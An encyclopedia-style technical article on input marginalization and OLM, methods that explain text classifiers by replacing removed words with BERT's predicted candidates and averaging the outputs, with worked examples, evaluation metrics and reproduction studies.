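# Marginalizing removed words over masked language model predictions

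## What it means to remove a word from a text

Marginalizing removed words is a technique for explaining the output of a text classifier, a program that sorts texts into classes such as favourable and unfavourable film reviews. It belongs to a large family of methods that take a word out of the input and measure how far the output moves. Most of these methods close the gap or put a placeholder in it. This one fills the gap with words that a language model predicts for that position, runs the classifier on each filled text and averages the outputs. Two groups published versions of it for text in the same year. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, called theirs input marginalization, or IM. Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, called a closely related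 method OLM. (NLP is natural language processing.)

Such a method gives each word a score, called its attribution. The classifier under study is called the explained model. A positive attribution means the word pushed the explained model towards the class in question, and a negative one means it pushed the model away. The replacement words come from the infiller, a separate language model with its own training data. Much of the argument over the technique is about how much the infiller's predictions affect scores that should describe only the explained model.

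### Scoring words by taking them out

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) gave an early demonstration on text in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*. They trained three neural networks on sentences from film reviews, erased one word at a time and recorded the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label (the logarithm of the probability the network gave it). For the most accurate network, "masterpiece", "sweetest" and "dreadful" had the highest scores. Some words had negative scores because the network gave the correct label a higher probability without them. One was "skip" in "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", which comes from a favourable review although "skip" is more typical of unfavourable ones. Computing these scores requires only the ability to rerun the network on altered text, not knowledge of its internals.

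*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 explanation methods that work by removing parts of the input, and shows that three choices define each method: how to remove a part, which model behaviour to observe, and how to summarize the results as scores. The simplest way to summarize them is to remove one word at a time and report each change. LIME, a widely used alternative, hides many random subsets of words, fits a linear model to the resulting outputs, and uses the linear model's weights as the scores. The three choices are independent, so a researcher can change how words are removed, as marginalization proposes, and keep the rest of the method.

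### No output for a text with a hole in it

The attribution of a word is the model's output for the full text minus its output for the text without the word. Harbecke and Alt take this formula from Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko, who in 2008 proposed explaining a prediction by comparing it with the average prediction when one input feature varies. Harbecke and Alt point out that the subtracted term is "not accurately defined". A classifier is defined only for complete inputs, so it has no output for an input with a part missing.

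When a word is removed from a text, something has to stand in for the missing value. Covert and colleagues set two conditions for a function that handles this. It must agree with the model when nothing is removed, and its output must not depend on the removed words. For example, "The film was great" and "The film was awful" must give the same result once the last word is removed. Many functions meet both conditions, and choosing a removal rule means choosing one of them.

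Text classifiers accept sentences of any length, so a word can be removed by deleting it, and many methods do this. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) goes too far when it lists omitting words from a tokenized sequence among the things one often cannot do. But deleting a word gives the model's output for a different, shorter sentence, and it is unclear whether that equals "the output without this word".

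### What the model receives under each rule

Suppose we remove the last word from the review "The film was great". A modern classifier reads the review as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words, each with a number) and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token.

Under leave-one-out deletion, the model receives "The film was". The input is one token shorter, and if the deleted word had been in the middle, every later word would have shifted one position earlier. Nothing in the input shows that a word is missing. The damage depends on the word. Deleting "very" from "a very good film" leaves ordinary English, deleting "good" leaves a fragment or a different claim, and deleting "not" from "not great" leaves a grammatical sentence with the opposite meaning.

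Fixed-token replacement keeps the length of the text and puts the same token in the gap every time. With the padding token, the model receives "The film was" followed by [PAD]. This token normally fills out short sentences so that a computer can process them alongside longer ones, so it usually appears after the end of a text, not in the middle. Kim and colleagues call this rule zero erasure because the padding token has the number zero in the vocabulary they use. Other researchers replace the word's embedding with a vector of zeros. The two inputs can differ, since a padding token can have a nonzero embedding, while the zero vector typically isn't the embedding of any word.

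The unknown-word token, [UNK], marks a word outside the model's vocabulary. Replacing a word with [UNK] gives the model something like "The film was (some word not in the vocabulary)", which is a reasonable description of a missing word. But models that build rare words out of smaller pieces seldom need the token, so the classifier may have seen very few examples of it.

The mask token, [MASK], comes from the training of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, where it marks a position whose word the model has to predict. A classifier built on BERT inherits the token's embedding, which therefore has some connection to a word's absence. A related rule leaves the word in place but blocks the other positions from using it. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) introduced this rule for Transformers, the type of network to which BERT belongs, in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability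 and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, and called it attention mask.

Finally, one can replace the word with another. The model then receives the kind of text it was built to process, such as "The film was long" or "The film was bad". But a single replacement is a poor substitute for removal, because the change in output reflects adding "bad" as much as removing "great". Averaging over many replacements reduces the effect of the added words, but requires choosing which words to use and how much weight to give each.

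### Inputs unlike the training data

The case for using real words rests on the idea of an out-of-distribution input, which Hase and colleagues define as one that does not come from the distribution of the model's training data, or of its fine-tuning data if it was fine-tuned. A model's output on such an input may be unreliable because no training example corrected the model on inputs like it.

Harbecke and Alt illustrate the danger with a hypothetical sentiment model that treats every ungrammatical text as negative. It correctly classifies "It 's a masterpiece." as positive. Deleting "masterpiece" leaves "It 's a .", which the model classifies as negative. The word therefore gets a large attribution, which looks right. But many other deletions also break the grammar, and those words get large attributions too, whether or not they carry any sentiment. In a negative review, the same deletions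 change nothing because the output is already negative, so even the harshest word can score zero. The scores would then reflect how the model handles syntax rather than how important the words are.

Kim and colleagues give a milder case from a real classifier. For the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun." the predicted probability was 0.979. It fell to 0.890 when the padding token replaced the second comma, but only to 0.977 when the word "a" did. A comma before "great fun" has little to do with sentiment, so most of the drop looks like a reaction to the padding. A cruder example comes from *OmniTrace* (2026), which tests attributions by hiding parts of the input to a model that handles text, images and sound. Replacing a random text passage with blank tokens lowered the log-probability by only 0.03 nats per token. Giving all the tokens in the passage the same average embedding lowered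 it by 1.70 nats, which divides a probability by about 5.5. This drop was almost the same regardless of which passage was replaced, so it cannot measure what the passage contributed.

Hase and colleagues, who share this worry, also raise a serious objection to it. For one particular trained model nothing is ambiguous, because someone replaced the word and the output changed. If the hypothetical sentiment model gives lower scores to broken grammar, deletion correctly measures that effect. They reply that people expect an attribution to show what the model learned from data. Suppose a developer trains BERT to label single words as positive or negative, then explains each label by swapping the word for the mask token. Every attribution now depends on the model's output for a lone mask token. The training data contained no such input, so that part of the attribution largely reflects the model's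 starting weights, random seed and training settings.

Whether a token is out of distribution therefore depends on how the model was trained. Kim and colleagues left the mask token out of their comparisons because their classifiers were not trained with it. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) nevertheless replaces words with a mask token in large language models, on the ground that this cancels a word's meaning "without introducing out-of-distribution artifacts". *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) is more careful and ties the mask's meaning to training. Its model learned to predict masked tokens at every position, so the mask came to represent missing information. Models that write from left to right had no such training, and they never learned to treat padding or zero vectors as missing information either. By that reasoning,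 the mask token is a good substitute for a removed word only in some models, and is an arbitrary symbol in the rest.

The distortion can also push predictions toward a particular class. Sridhar and colleagues describe a brain-scan classifier that correctly detected a tumour until they blacked out irrelevant parts of the image. It then predicted "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. They call this missingness bias and measure it by how much the frequencies of the predicted classes differ between intact and altered inputs. They list averaging over plausible replacements as one of the remedies, but warn that such methods can introduce their own artefacts.

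### Predicting a hidden word

Finding plausible replacements requires a model of which words fit a gap. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained one with an exercise much like the cloze tests in which language pupils fill in blanks. They picked 15 per cent of the tokens in each text at random and trained the network to recover them from the words on both sides. A model trained this way is called a masked language model. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example "this movie is great", in which "great" is masked and the model must recover it.

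For attribution, it matters that the model outputs a probability distribution over its whole vocabulary. At the masked position, the network scores each of some 30,000 entries, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The model uses context from both sides of the mask, so its distribution for the gap in "The film was ___ and I left early" can take account of the words "I left early". A model that uses only the preceding words would predict the gap without that information.

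These probabilities measure how likely a word is to occur, not how similar it is in meaning, so "great" and "terrible" can both be likely in the same gap. They also depend on the training text, which for BERT was a collection of books and the English Wikipedia. After "The film was", an encyclopedia may well continue with "released", which is grammatical but useless to a sentiment classifier. Harbecke and Alt concede that a language model can produce correct sentences that make no sense for the task, and that it sometimes produces incorrect ones.

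### Averaging over the candidates

The formula follows from the law of total probability. Write x₋ᵢ for the text with word i hidden, w for a candidate word and y for the class of interest. Exactly one word stands in the gap, so the possibilities exclude each other and between them cover every case. The probability of y is then the sum, over all candidates, of the probability that w stands in the gap and the class is y:

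p(y | x₋ᵢ) = Σ_w p(y, w | x₋ᵢ)

Each joint probability splits into the probability of the word given the context, times the probability of the class given the completed text:

p(y | x₋ᵢ) = Σ_w p(w | x₋ᵢ) · p(y | w, x₋ᵢ)

Statisticians call summing out a variable in this way marginalizing. The infiller supplies p(w | x₋ᵢ). The explained model supplies p(y | w, x₋ᵢ) from complete texts, the only inputs it can handle. The word's attribution is the explained model's output for the original text minus the sum.

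The algebra is exact only if both factors come from one joint distribution of texts and labels. In practice they come from two models trained separately, often on different kinds of writing, so Harbecke and Alt write the formula with an "approximately equal" sign. Covert and colleagues argue that averaging over the conditional distribution, which takes the rest of the input into account, is the only removal rule consistent with the standard axioms of probability. However, their argument concerns the true conditional distribution, which BERT only estimates.

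Some of the methods in their catalogue draw replacements uniformly from all possible values, and others draw them by overall frequency, regardless of context. In a sentence, uniform draws would mostly produce nonsense. Drawing by frequency would often insert "the" or "of", which brings back the broken grammar that the replacement was meant to avoid.

This example uses invented numbers and only three candidates to show the arithmetic. The model being explained gives "The film was great" a 0.95 probability of being positive.

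| Word in the gap | Probability from the infiller | Output of the explained model | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.475 |
| bad | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| long | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.150 |
| Average | | | 0.635 |

The attribution of "great" is 0.95 − 0.635 = 0.315. This calculation keeps "great" among the candidates. Dropping it and rescaling the other two probabilities to 0.4 and 0.6 would lower the average to 0.32 and double the attribution to 0.63. But the stand-in would then depend on which word had been removed, which would violate the second of Covert and colleagues' conditions. They find the same fault in the tabular version of LIME, which draws its replacements from every value except the original.

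Some authors report the difference in log odds instead. The log odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1−p), so the same change in p makes a larger difference near 0 and 1. With base-2 logarithms, a rise from 0.50 to 0.60 increases the log odds by 0.58, while a rise from 0.89 to 0.99 increases them by 3.61. In the constructed example, the attribution becomes 3.45. Using log odds can alter comparisons between texts, because a word may get a large score for a small change in probability when the model classifies its sentence with near certainty.

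### Judging the scores

An attribution can look sensible and still misrepresent the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates plausibility, or how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects how the model reached its output. In the paper's example, a judge sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. The paper also rules out asking people to grade faithfulness, since anyone who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation.

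Researchers test attributions on the model itself. In the deletion test, they remove the highest-scored parts of the input first and watch how the output changes. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) defined a version for images that plots the probability of the predicted class against the share of pixels removed and measures the area under the curve. A steep fall gives a small area, which counts as a good result. The usual counterpart for text is comprehensiveness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines it as the score of the originally predicted class minus the score of that same class after the selected words are deleted. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists comprehensiveness beside sufficiency, the drop when only the top-scored words remain.

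Tests of this kind assume that the parts of an input contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this assumption but do not endorse it. In "a great, great film", for example, either "great" may be dispensable, but not both.

The tests also need a removal rule, which raises the same difficulty. Petsiuk and colleagues noted that every way of removing pixels can introduce spurious evidence. For the deletion test, they chose constant values over blurring, partly because a good classifier could often fill in small blurred regions from their surroundings, and they wanted it to fail as quickly as possible. A fast fall in the curve may therefore mean that the attributions identified the parts the model relied on, or that the removal method did the most damage there.

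## Averaging a classifier's output over BERT's guesses

Kim and colleagues borrowed IM's averaging step from research on images. An early image method replaced removed pixels with values drawn from a bell curve, which real pixels don't follow. Later methods, including one by Kim and colleagues, used neural networks to produce more realistic content. For text, they could start from an existing model, because BERT already gives a probability for every word that might fill a gap.

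A word's IM score depends on how the explained model handles the other words that could have stood in its place, whereas its score under deletion or padding depends on how the model handles its absence. In one example, the model correctly classified a sentence beginning "It's a bit disappointing that it only manages to be decent" as unfavourable, and IM gave "bit" a negative score for that class. Alternatives such as "very" would have made the review harsher, so "bit" softened it by comparison. Replacing "bit" with the padding token did not reveal this effect.

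### The score and the algorithm

IM reports a change in log odds, with base-2 logarithms:

attribution of word i = log₂ odds(p(y | x)) − log₂ odds(m)

Here p(y | x) is the explained model's output for the original text, and m is its average output over the infiller's candidates for position i. The score is in bits, so a score of 1 means the odds of the class are twice as high with the original word as with the average candidate, and −1 means they are half as high.

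To score one position, the algorithm goes through these steps:

1. Put the mask token at the position and run BERT once. This gives a probability for each of the 30,522 entries in BERT's vocabulary, including the original word.
2. Discard every candidate whose probability does not exceed a cut-off.
3. Put each remaining candidate at the position, run the explained model on the completed text, and multiply its output by the candidate's probability.
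4. Add up the products and divide by the total probability of the remaining candidates. The result is m.
5. Subtract the log odds of m from the log odds of the original output.

The algorithm then restores the original word and moves on to the next position. Only BERT receives the mask token. The algorithm uses only the explained model's outputs, so it works for any type of classifier. Kim and colleagues gave all their classifiers the same vocabulary as BERT, so every candidate was a valid input to the explained model. A classifier with a different vocabulary would need a conversion step.

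The division in step 4 appears in the paper's formula but not in its printed pseudocode, and omitting it would distort the scores. Suppose that a word has no effect, so that the output is 0.979 whichever candidate fills the gap, and that the discarded candidates together had 1 per cent of the probability. Without the division, m is 0.969 instead of 0.979, and the word receives a score of 0.57 bits instead of 0.

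### The comma, worked through

In "It's also, clearly, great fun.", putting the padding token in place of the second comma lowered the output from 0.979 to 0.890. For IM, Kim and colleagues list two of BERT's other candidates for that position. "A" has a probability of 0.009 and "not" has 0.002. If the comma itself takes all the rest, the sum looks like this:

| Token in the gap | Probability from BERT | Output of the explained model | Product |
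|---|---|---|---|
| , | 0.989 | 0.979 | 0.9682 |
| a | 0.009 | 0.977 | 0.0088 |
| not | 0.002 | 0.457 | 0.0009 |
| Average | | | 0.9779 |

The 0.989 is an assumption, since other words must have a small share. The drawing of the example in Kim and colleagues' conference version also includes the number 0.978, without a clear label. It matches the average in the table, but it could also be BERT's probability for the comma.

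The original output has log odds of 5.54 bits and the output with padding has 3.02, so the comma scores about 2.5 bits under the padding rule. That would mean a comma makes the odds of a favourable verdict almost six times higher. The average has log odds of 5.47 bits, so the comma scores about 0.07 bits under IM, which is a 5 per cent increase in the odds.

Nearly all of the remaining 0.07 comes from "not", a candidate to which BERT gives a probability of 0.002. It turns the sentence into "It's also, clearly not great fun", which reverses the meaning, and the classifier's output drops by more than half. IM averages the probabilities and then converts the result to log odds. Converting each output to log odds before averaging would shrink the comma's score to about 0.01. When the explained model is nearly certain, averaging first gives extra weight to rare candidates that reverse the meaning.

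### Skipping unlikely candidates

The full sum requires 30,522 runs of the model being explained for every position, or about 610,000 for a sentence of 20 tokens. Most of these runs contribute almost nothing, because BERT gives most of its vocabulary a negligible probability in any gap. Kim and colleagues therefore compared several ways of shortening the sum and measured how well the resulting scores correlated with those from the full sum.

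| Candidates kept | Average number per position | Correlation with the full sum |
|---|---|---|
| Probability above 10⁻⁶ | 3,186 | 0.9999 |
| Probability above 10⁻⁵ | 791 | 0.9999 |
| Probability above 10⁻⁴ | 171 | 0.9988 |
| Probability above 10⁻³ | 33 | 0.9928 |
| The 1,000 most likely | 1,000 | 0.9958 |
| The 100 most likely | 100 | 0.9823 |

The chosen probability cut-off, 10⁻⁵, keeps 791 candidates on average, or 2.6 per cent of the vocabulary, with no visible loss of accuracy. A probability cut-off also works better than a fixed number of candidates. With a cut-off of 10⁻³, the algorithm needs only 33 runs per position and still comes closer to the full sum than with the 100 most likely words. This is because the number of plausible words varies from gap to gap. Hardly anything but "front" fits "in ___ of a large crowd", whereas hundreds of adjectives fit "a ___ film", so a fixed number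 wastes runs on the first gap and leaves out plausible words for the second.

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, cut the sum much further, to the ten most likely candidates. On film reviews these ten covered 81 per cent of BERT's probability on average. The shorter version did about as well as the original on the two summary measures they checked, but its scores for individual words matched the original's less closely, with an average correlation of 0.72. In the review "a solid examination of the male midlife crisis." the word "solid" scored about 6 bits in both versions, but the full stop's score fell from 1.23 bits to 0.06.

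A full stop's score can rise or fall by a whole bit because the classifier was almost certain about this review, with an output of 0.9994. When the output is this close to 1, candidates with a combined probability of one in a thousand can change a score by 1.4 bits if they reverse the classification. It is therefore reasonable to keep only ten candidates when looking for the most important word in a sentence, but the small scores are not worth reading closely.

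### Two words together

Single-word scores can miss words that do the same job, such as the two adjectives in "a great, great film". Kim and colleagues extend the formula to score a pair of words at positions i and j jointly. Write v for a candidate at j and w for a candidate at i:

p(y | x₋ᵢ,ⱼ) = Σ_v Σ_w p(y | w, v, x₋ᵢ,ⱼ) · p(w | v, x₋ᵢ,ⱼ) · p(v | x₋ᵢ,ⱼ)

BERT supplies the last two factors in turn. For example, suppose the pair is "great" and "fun" in "The film was great fun". With both words masked, BERT first predicts the last one, and its candidates might include "fun" and "rubbish". BERT then predicts the other word separately for each candidate, with that candidate filled in. It may favour "great" or "good" before "fun", and "utter" before "rubbish". Filling the two gaps independently would also produce mismatched pairs such as "utter fun". The two words do not have to be neighbours.

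One weakness is that the answer may depend on which gap BERT fills first. The order makes no difference in a true joint distribution, but BERT learned to predict masked words separately, so its predictions need not match a single joint distribution. The amount of computation is a bigger obstacle. If each gap has 791 candidates, scoring one pair of gaps takes about 626,000 runs of the explained model, and the experiments score one token at a time.

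*Using Interpretation Methods for Model Enhancement* (2024) builds IM into a procedure for improving models with rationales, the words that justify a label. Scoring each of these words separately became impractical as the texts got longer and the number of rationales increased. To reduce computation, the method gives the whole group one score, based on a weighted average over a set of filled-in texts. It fills the gaps with the most probable words instead of sampling them.

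### The classifiers and the replacement curve

Kim and colleagues tested IM on two tasks. The first, SST-2, involves classifying sentences from film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. They trained three classifiers on it: a convolutional network, which detects short patterns of neighbouring words; an LSTM, which processes the words in sequence; and a fine-tuned BERT. Their test accuracies were 73, 78 and 86 per cent. The second task, SNLI, involves classifying whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or leaves it open. Their LSTM got 63 per cent of these right.

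They made little effort to raise these accuracies, arguing that accuracy doesn't matter for judging an explanation method. This is fair for a method that should work on any model, but it makes the examples harder to assess. A classifier that misjudges a quarter of all reviews may well rely on strange words, and a correct attribution would then look strange too.

Kim and colleagues' main measurement is a deletion test that replaces a sentence's words one after another, highest-scored first, with words sampled from BERT's predictions. They avoid constant fillers because those would bring back the out-of-distribution inputs that IM is meant to avoid. They call the area under the resulting curve AUC_rep, and a smaller area is again better. The test stops after replacing 20 per cent of the tokens because BERT was trained on texts with only a small share of the words hidden, and its predictions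 get worse when too many are missing.

Over 700 SST-2 sentences, the average area (lower is better) was 0.4972 for IM, 0.5170 for the unknown-word token and 0.5284 for the padding token. In an appendix, Kim and colleagues add four other well-known attribution methods, all of which did worse than IM: DeepLIFT (0.5261), Integrated Gradients (0.5387), a gradient-based version of SHAP (0.5588) and LIME (0.6618).

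The margin over the unknown-word token is only 0.02, and the results include no error bars or random ordering of the words for comparison. It is unclear which of the three classifiers produced the figures. Since BERT fills the gaps both in IM and in the test, the metric favors IM, a bias that Pham and colleagues later documented.

The choice of baselines also limits the result. Kim and colleagues compare IM with two fixed tokens, but not with leave-one-out deletion or the mask token. They say they omitted the mask token, which was not used in training the classifiers, because it would "obviously" create out-of-distribution inputs. This reason is strange, since they included the other two tokens precisely to show that out-of-distribution replacements give worse attributions. The mask token would have been another test of that claim, and an interesting one, because only the BERT classifier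 had seen it in pretraining. They give no reason for leaving out deletion, although they warn when discussing their metric that removing a token can cause the same problem.

### Checking against words that people had tagged

SST-2 also tags individual words by sentiment, which allows a comparison that does not involve BERT. For sentences that the explained model correctly classified as positive, Kim and colleagues measured the share of positively tagged words that were among the ten tokens with the highest attributions. Across 100 sentences, this share averaged 0.72 for IM and 0.64 for the padding rule.

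Allowing ten tokens is generous. SST-2 sentences average about 20 tokens, according to Pham and colleagues, so ten tokens picked at random from a typical sentence would include about half of the positive words. Both methods find some positive words beyond that baseline, and IM finds somewhat more.

The difference is larger for neutral words, whose average score over 500 explained predictions was 0.053 under IM and 0.175 under the padding rule. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the infiller, which gives low probability to the kind of token that disrupts the classifier's output. That fits the comma example, where padding produced a high score and BERT's candidates did not. However, they don't report the average score of positive words, so we can't tell whether IM lowered the scores of neutral words in particular or of all words. Neutral words such as "the" and "of" are often easy to guess,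 and IM gives guessable words low scores regardless of how the classifier uses them.

Both comparisons also measure agreement with people, which Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. They should instead test faithfulness, meaning how accurately the attribution reflects what the classifier does. If a poorly trained classifier reacts to commas, a faithful attribution should give commas a high score, but these tests would count that as an error.

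Kim and colleagues also used IM to look for the causes of misclassifications. The sentence "if steven soderbergh's 'solaris' is a failure it is a glorious failure" is labelled favourable, but the LSTM and BERT both classified it as unfavourable. "Failure" had a very high score for the wrong class in both models, which suggests that they relied on that word and did not account for the reversal at the end. Another review praises a band's courage as inspiring, "especially for aging hippies (this one included)". The LSTM misclassified it, with "included" strongly influencing the prediction, while BERT relied on "inspiring" and classified it correctly.

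Across 500 explained predictions on SNLI, words in the hypothesis scored about twice as high as words in the premise. Kim and colleagues suggest that the classifier learned to focus on the hypothesis because the dataset pairs the same premise with several different hypotheses. This is a sensible guess, but it assumes that removed words are equally hard for BERT to predict in both sentences, which they did not check.

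### Two attempts to reproduce the result

In *Interpretation of NLP Models with Input Marginalization*, Mehta, Patwardhan and colleagues rebuilt the method from scratch for a course at the University of Washington. They trained each type of classifier once and reached accuracies similar to the original paper's, though their BERT classifier did better, at 92 per cent. Pham and colleagues also reproduced the replacement curve, using a BERT classifier of about the same accuracy.

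| Average area under the replacement curve (lower is better) | Padding token | Unknown-word token | IM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 0.5284 | 0.5170 | 0.4972 |
| Mehta and colleagues | 0.5608 | 0.5328 | 0.4834 |
| Pham and colleagues, full method | – | – | 0.4824 |
| Pham and colleagues, ten candidates | 0.4970 | 0.5047 | 0.4922 |

IM came first every time, so the basic result holds up, but the size of its lead varied. IM beat the padding rule by 0.031 in the original, 0.077 in the course project and between 0.005 and 0.015 in the work of Pham and colleagues, where padding also beat the unknown-word token.

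The three groups describe the metric differently, which may explain part of the spread. The original samples each replacement from BERT's predictions, while Pham and colleagues describe it as using BERT's single most likely word. Mehta and colleagues' written definition uses the padding token instead of BERT, and it starts with the lowest-scored words. The order is probably a slip in the notation, because elsewhere they describe the test as replacing high-scoring words, but the padding token is harder to explain that way. If they did use it, IM beat its rival on a test that fills gaps the way the rival does, which would be better evidence than the original experiment provides. They also complain that the original paper explains the metric too briefly.

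The coloured sentences were harder to reproduce than the ranking. On film reviews, most of the highlighted words matched, with "brilliant" and "romantic" counting towards a favourable verdict. But IM gave "great" a negative score in one favourable review, and the SNLI results differed considerably from the published ones. Mehta and colleagues suggest that small differences between the models and in the colour scale caused these mismatches. They trained each model only once, so they could not tell how much the attributions vary between runs. They did not report the tests with tagged words or the comparisons of cut-offs and infillers.

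They did try one extension, to a language model that writes text. Such a model has no class to predict, so they scored each word by its effect on the probability of the whole sentence. In one short sentence, the name "sam" scored high. They went no further because the method takes too much computation. Every candidate requires the probability of a complete sentence, which their model computes one token at a time. For a vocabulary of V entries and a sentence of T tokens, this takes on the order of V × T² runs of the model.

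### Four infillers for one classifier

Kim and colleagues ran one more experiment, and it bears directly on how much of an attribution comes from the infiller. They took the BERT classifier for film reviews, left it as it was, and explained the same predictions with four different sources of replacement words:

- a uniform distribution, in which each of the 30,522 vocabulary entries is equally likely
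- word frequency, in which each entry is as likely as it is common in the training data, whatever the context
- the standard pre-trained BERT
- BERT after two further rounds of masked-word training on the SST-2 reviews

Results are reported for two sentences, "a deep and meaningful film." and "the performances take the movie to a higher level." The uniform distribution gave poor attributions, and word frequency gave slightly clearer but still misleading ones, as one would expect from infillers that ignore context. Pre-trained BERT highlighted the words that carry the praise, but it also gave notable scores to "film" (0.256) and "movie" (0.631). With fine-tuned BERT, these scores fell to 0.007 and 0.321.

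Rearranging the average shows where such a change comes from. Write q(w) for the infiller's probability of candidate w. On the scale of plain probabilities, the attribution of a word is

p(y | x) − m = Σ_w q(w) · (p(y | x) − p(y | w, x₋ᵢ))

The term in parentheses is the gap between the explained model's output for the original text and its output with w in place. These gaps depend only on the explained model, and the infiller determines the weight of each gap. Fine-tuning BERT changed only these weights, so the whole fall from 0.256 to 0.007 came from the infiller.

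The likely cause is a mismatch of subject matter. BERT was pre-trained on books and Wikipedia, so after "a deep and meaningful" it may give "relationship" or "conversation" at least as much probability as "film". A classifier trained only on film reviews could respond unpredictably to those words. After further training on reviews, BERT should give more probability to "film" and its near-synonyms, for which the gap is small or zero. This explanation is a guess, because Kim and colleagues don't list the candidates.

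They conclude that a better language model gives more accurate attributions. The experiment supports a weaker claim, because they judged the scores by whether the highlighted words ought to matter for sentiment. By that standard, "film" should score near zero. But if favourable reviews in the training data use "film" more often than "movie", a classifier could learn that difference, and a score near zero would hide it. They report no replacement-curve results for the four infillers, which might have helped to choose between them.

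The fine-tuned version is still preferable because it comes closer to the single distribution of texts that the formula behind IM assumes. With it, the score of "film" measures how the classifier's output for this sentence compares with its output for the sentences that reviewers would typically have written instead. With pre-trained BERT, the comparison is with sentences from a less clearly defined population of writers. Both scores depend on the infiller as well as the classifier, so an IM score means little unless the infiller is named.

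Small changes in the infiller's probabilities can change a word's score considerably. In the comma example, suppose BERT had given "not" a probability of 0.02 instead of 0.002, and lowered the comma's probability by the same amount. The comma would still be by far the most likely token, but its score would rise from 0.07 bits to 0.60 with the same classifier.

The infiller's overall quality doesn't predict how far a particular score will move, either. Pham and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT on SST-2 and measured its average error in predicting hidden words (the cross-entropy, for which lower is better) on 1,821 test sentences. Fine-tuning reduced the error only from 3.50 to 3.29. Because this is an average over 35,025 tokens, a small improvement can hide a large shift for the few words that are especially common in film reviews, probably including "film" and "movie".

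## Resampling words with a language model and checking the scores against axioms

OLM uses the same kind of average as IM. Kim and colleagues supported IM with a deletion test, but Harbecke and Alt hold that an explanation method should come from theory, because the aim is to analyse the model and not people's understanding of it. They therefore checked OLM against axioms, which are properties that any good attribution ought to have. Nine months later, Harbecke's thesis, *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021), presented OLM again and added to the theory of explanation methods.

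### Plain differences and sampled words

The OLM score of word i for class c is

r_c = f_c(x) − Σ_w p(w | x₋ᵢ) · f_c(x₋ᵢ, w)

Here f_c is the explained model's probability for the class and p is the infiller's probability for the replacement w. The score is a difference of probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1, whereas IM reports a difference in log odds. A score of 0.3 means the word raised the probability of the class by 30 percentage points compared with the average replacement. The comma in "It's also, clearly, great fun." scores about 0.001, compared with 0.089 under the padding rule.

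OLM also estimates the sum. In the paper's worked example, Harbecke and Alt draw 100 replacements per word from BERT's predictions and average the outputs. Each draw counts equally because likely words are already drawn more often. Outputs between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the standard error of an average over 100 draws is at most 0.05. That is precise enough to find the words that matter most in a sentence, but not to rank two words whose scores differ by a few hundredths.

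Sampling would work less well with log odds. BERT gave "not" a probability of 0.002 as a replacement for the comma, so "not" has an 18 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 100 draws. One appearance raises the comma's plain score by only 0.005. In log odds it would add about 0.33 bits, because the classifier is close to certainty, so the comma's score would vary noticeably from one set of draws to another.

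### Words made of several pieces

IM scores single tokens. OLM's formula applies to any unit of text, including phrases, and Harbecke and Alt chose whole words for their experiments. Word scores are easier to interpret because people read words, but the infiller predicts tokens, and many words consist of several tokens.

Suppose the vocabulary stores "condescending" as "condescend" and "ing". Hiding only "ing" leaves "condescend" in place, so the infiller will nearly always restore the ending or substitute another, such as "ed". Every version keeps the meaning, so "ing" scores close to zero. Hiding only "condescend" leaves an ending that rules out most other words. The two scores do not add up to the word's score, because neither was measured with the whole word removed.

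Hiding both pieces requires choosing how many masks to put in the gap. With one mask, the infiller can return only words it stores in one piece, so rare and long words, including the original, are left out of the comparison. With two masks, the infiller may produce pieces that don't form a word if it fills them independently. Filling them in turn avoids most mismatches but takes more computation. The number of masks also reveals something about the hidden word's length, so the replacements depend on that length. This conflicts with Covert and colleagues' condition that the result must not depend on the removed word.

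Whole words have a practical advantage when the classifier and the language model have different vocabularies, because a replacement word can pass from one model to the other as ordinary text. Harbecke and Alt used BERT to generate replacement words when explaining classifiers built on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT that divides text into tokens differently.

### Scores that sum to zero over the classes

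A classifier's probabilities add up to one, so a word that raises the probability of one class must lower the combined probability of the others. Harbecke and Alt turned this into a new axiom, class zero-sum, which requires each word's scores to add up to zero across all classes. They argue that a method that gives a word a positive score for every class does not help anyone understand the model.

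OLM meets the axiom, and the proof takes one line:

Σ_c r_c = Σ_c f_c(x) − Σ_w p(w | x₋ᵢ) · Σ_c f_c(x₋ᵢ, w) = 1 − Σ_w p(w | x₋ᵢ) = 0

The explained model's probabilities add up to one for the original text and for every filled-in text, and so do the infiller's probabilities. The average prediction over the filled-in texts, weighted by the infiller's probabilities, therefore also adds up to one. Sampling preserves this total exactly because each of the 100 draws has a weight of one hundredth. A sum that skips unlikely candidates preserves it only if the remaining weights are rescaled.

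Log odds break the axiom when there are three or more classes. In this constructed case, the original word moves 0.3 of probability from class B to class A and leaves class C alone:

| Class | Output for the original text | Average over replacements | Plain difference | Log-odds difference (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.00 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −2.58 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
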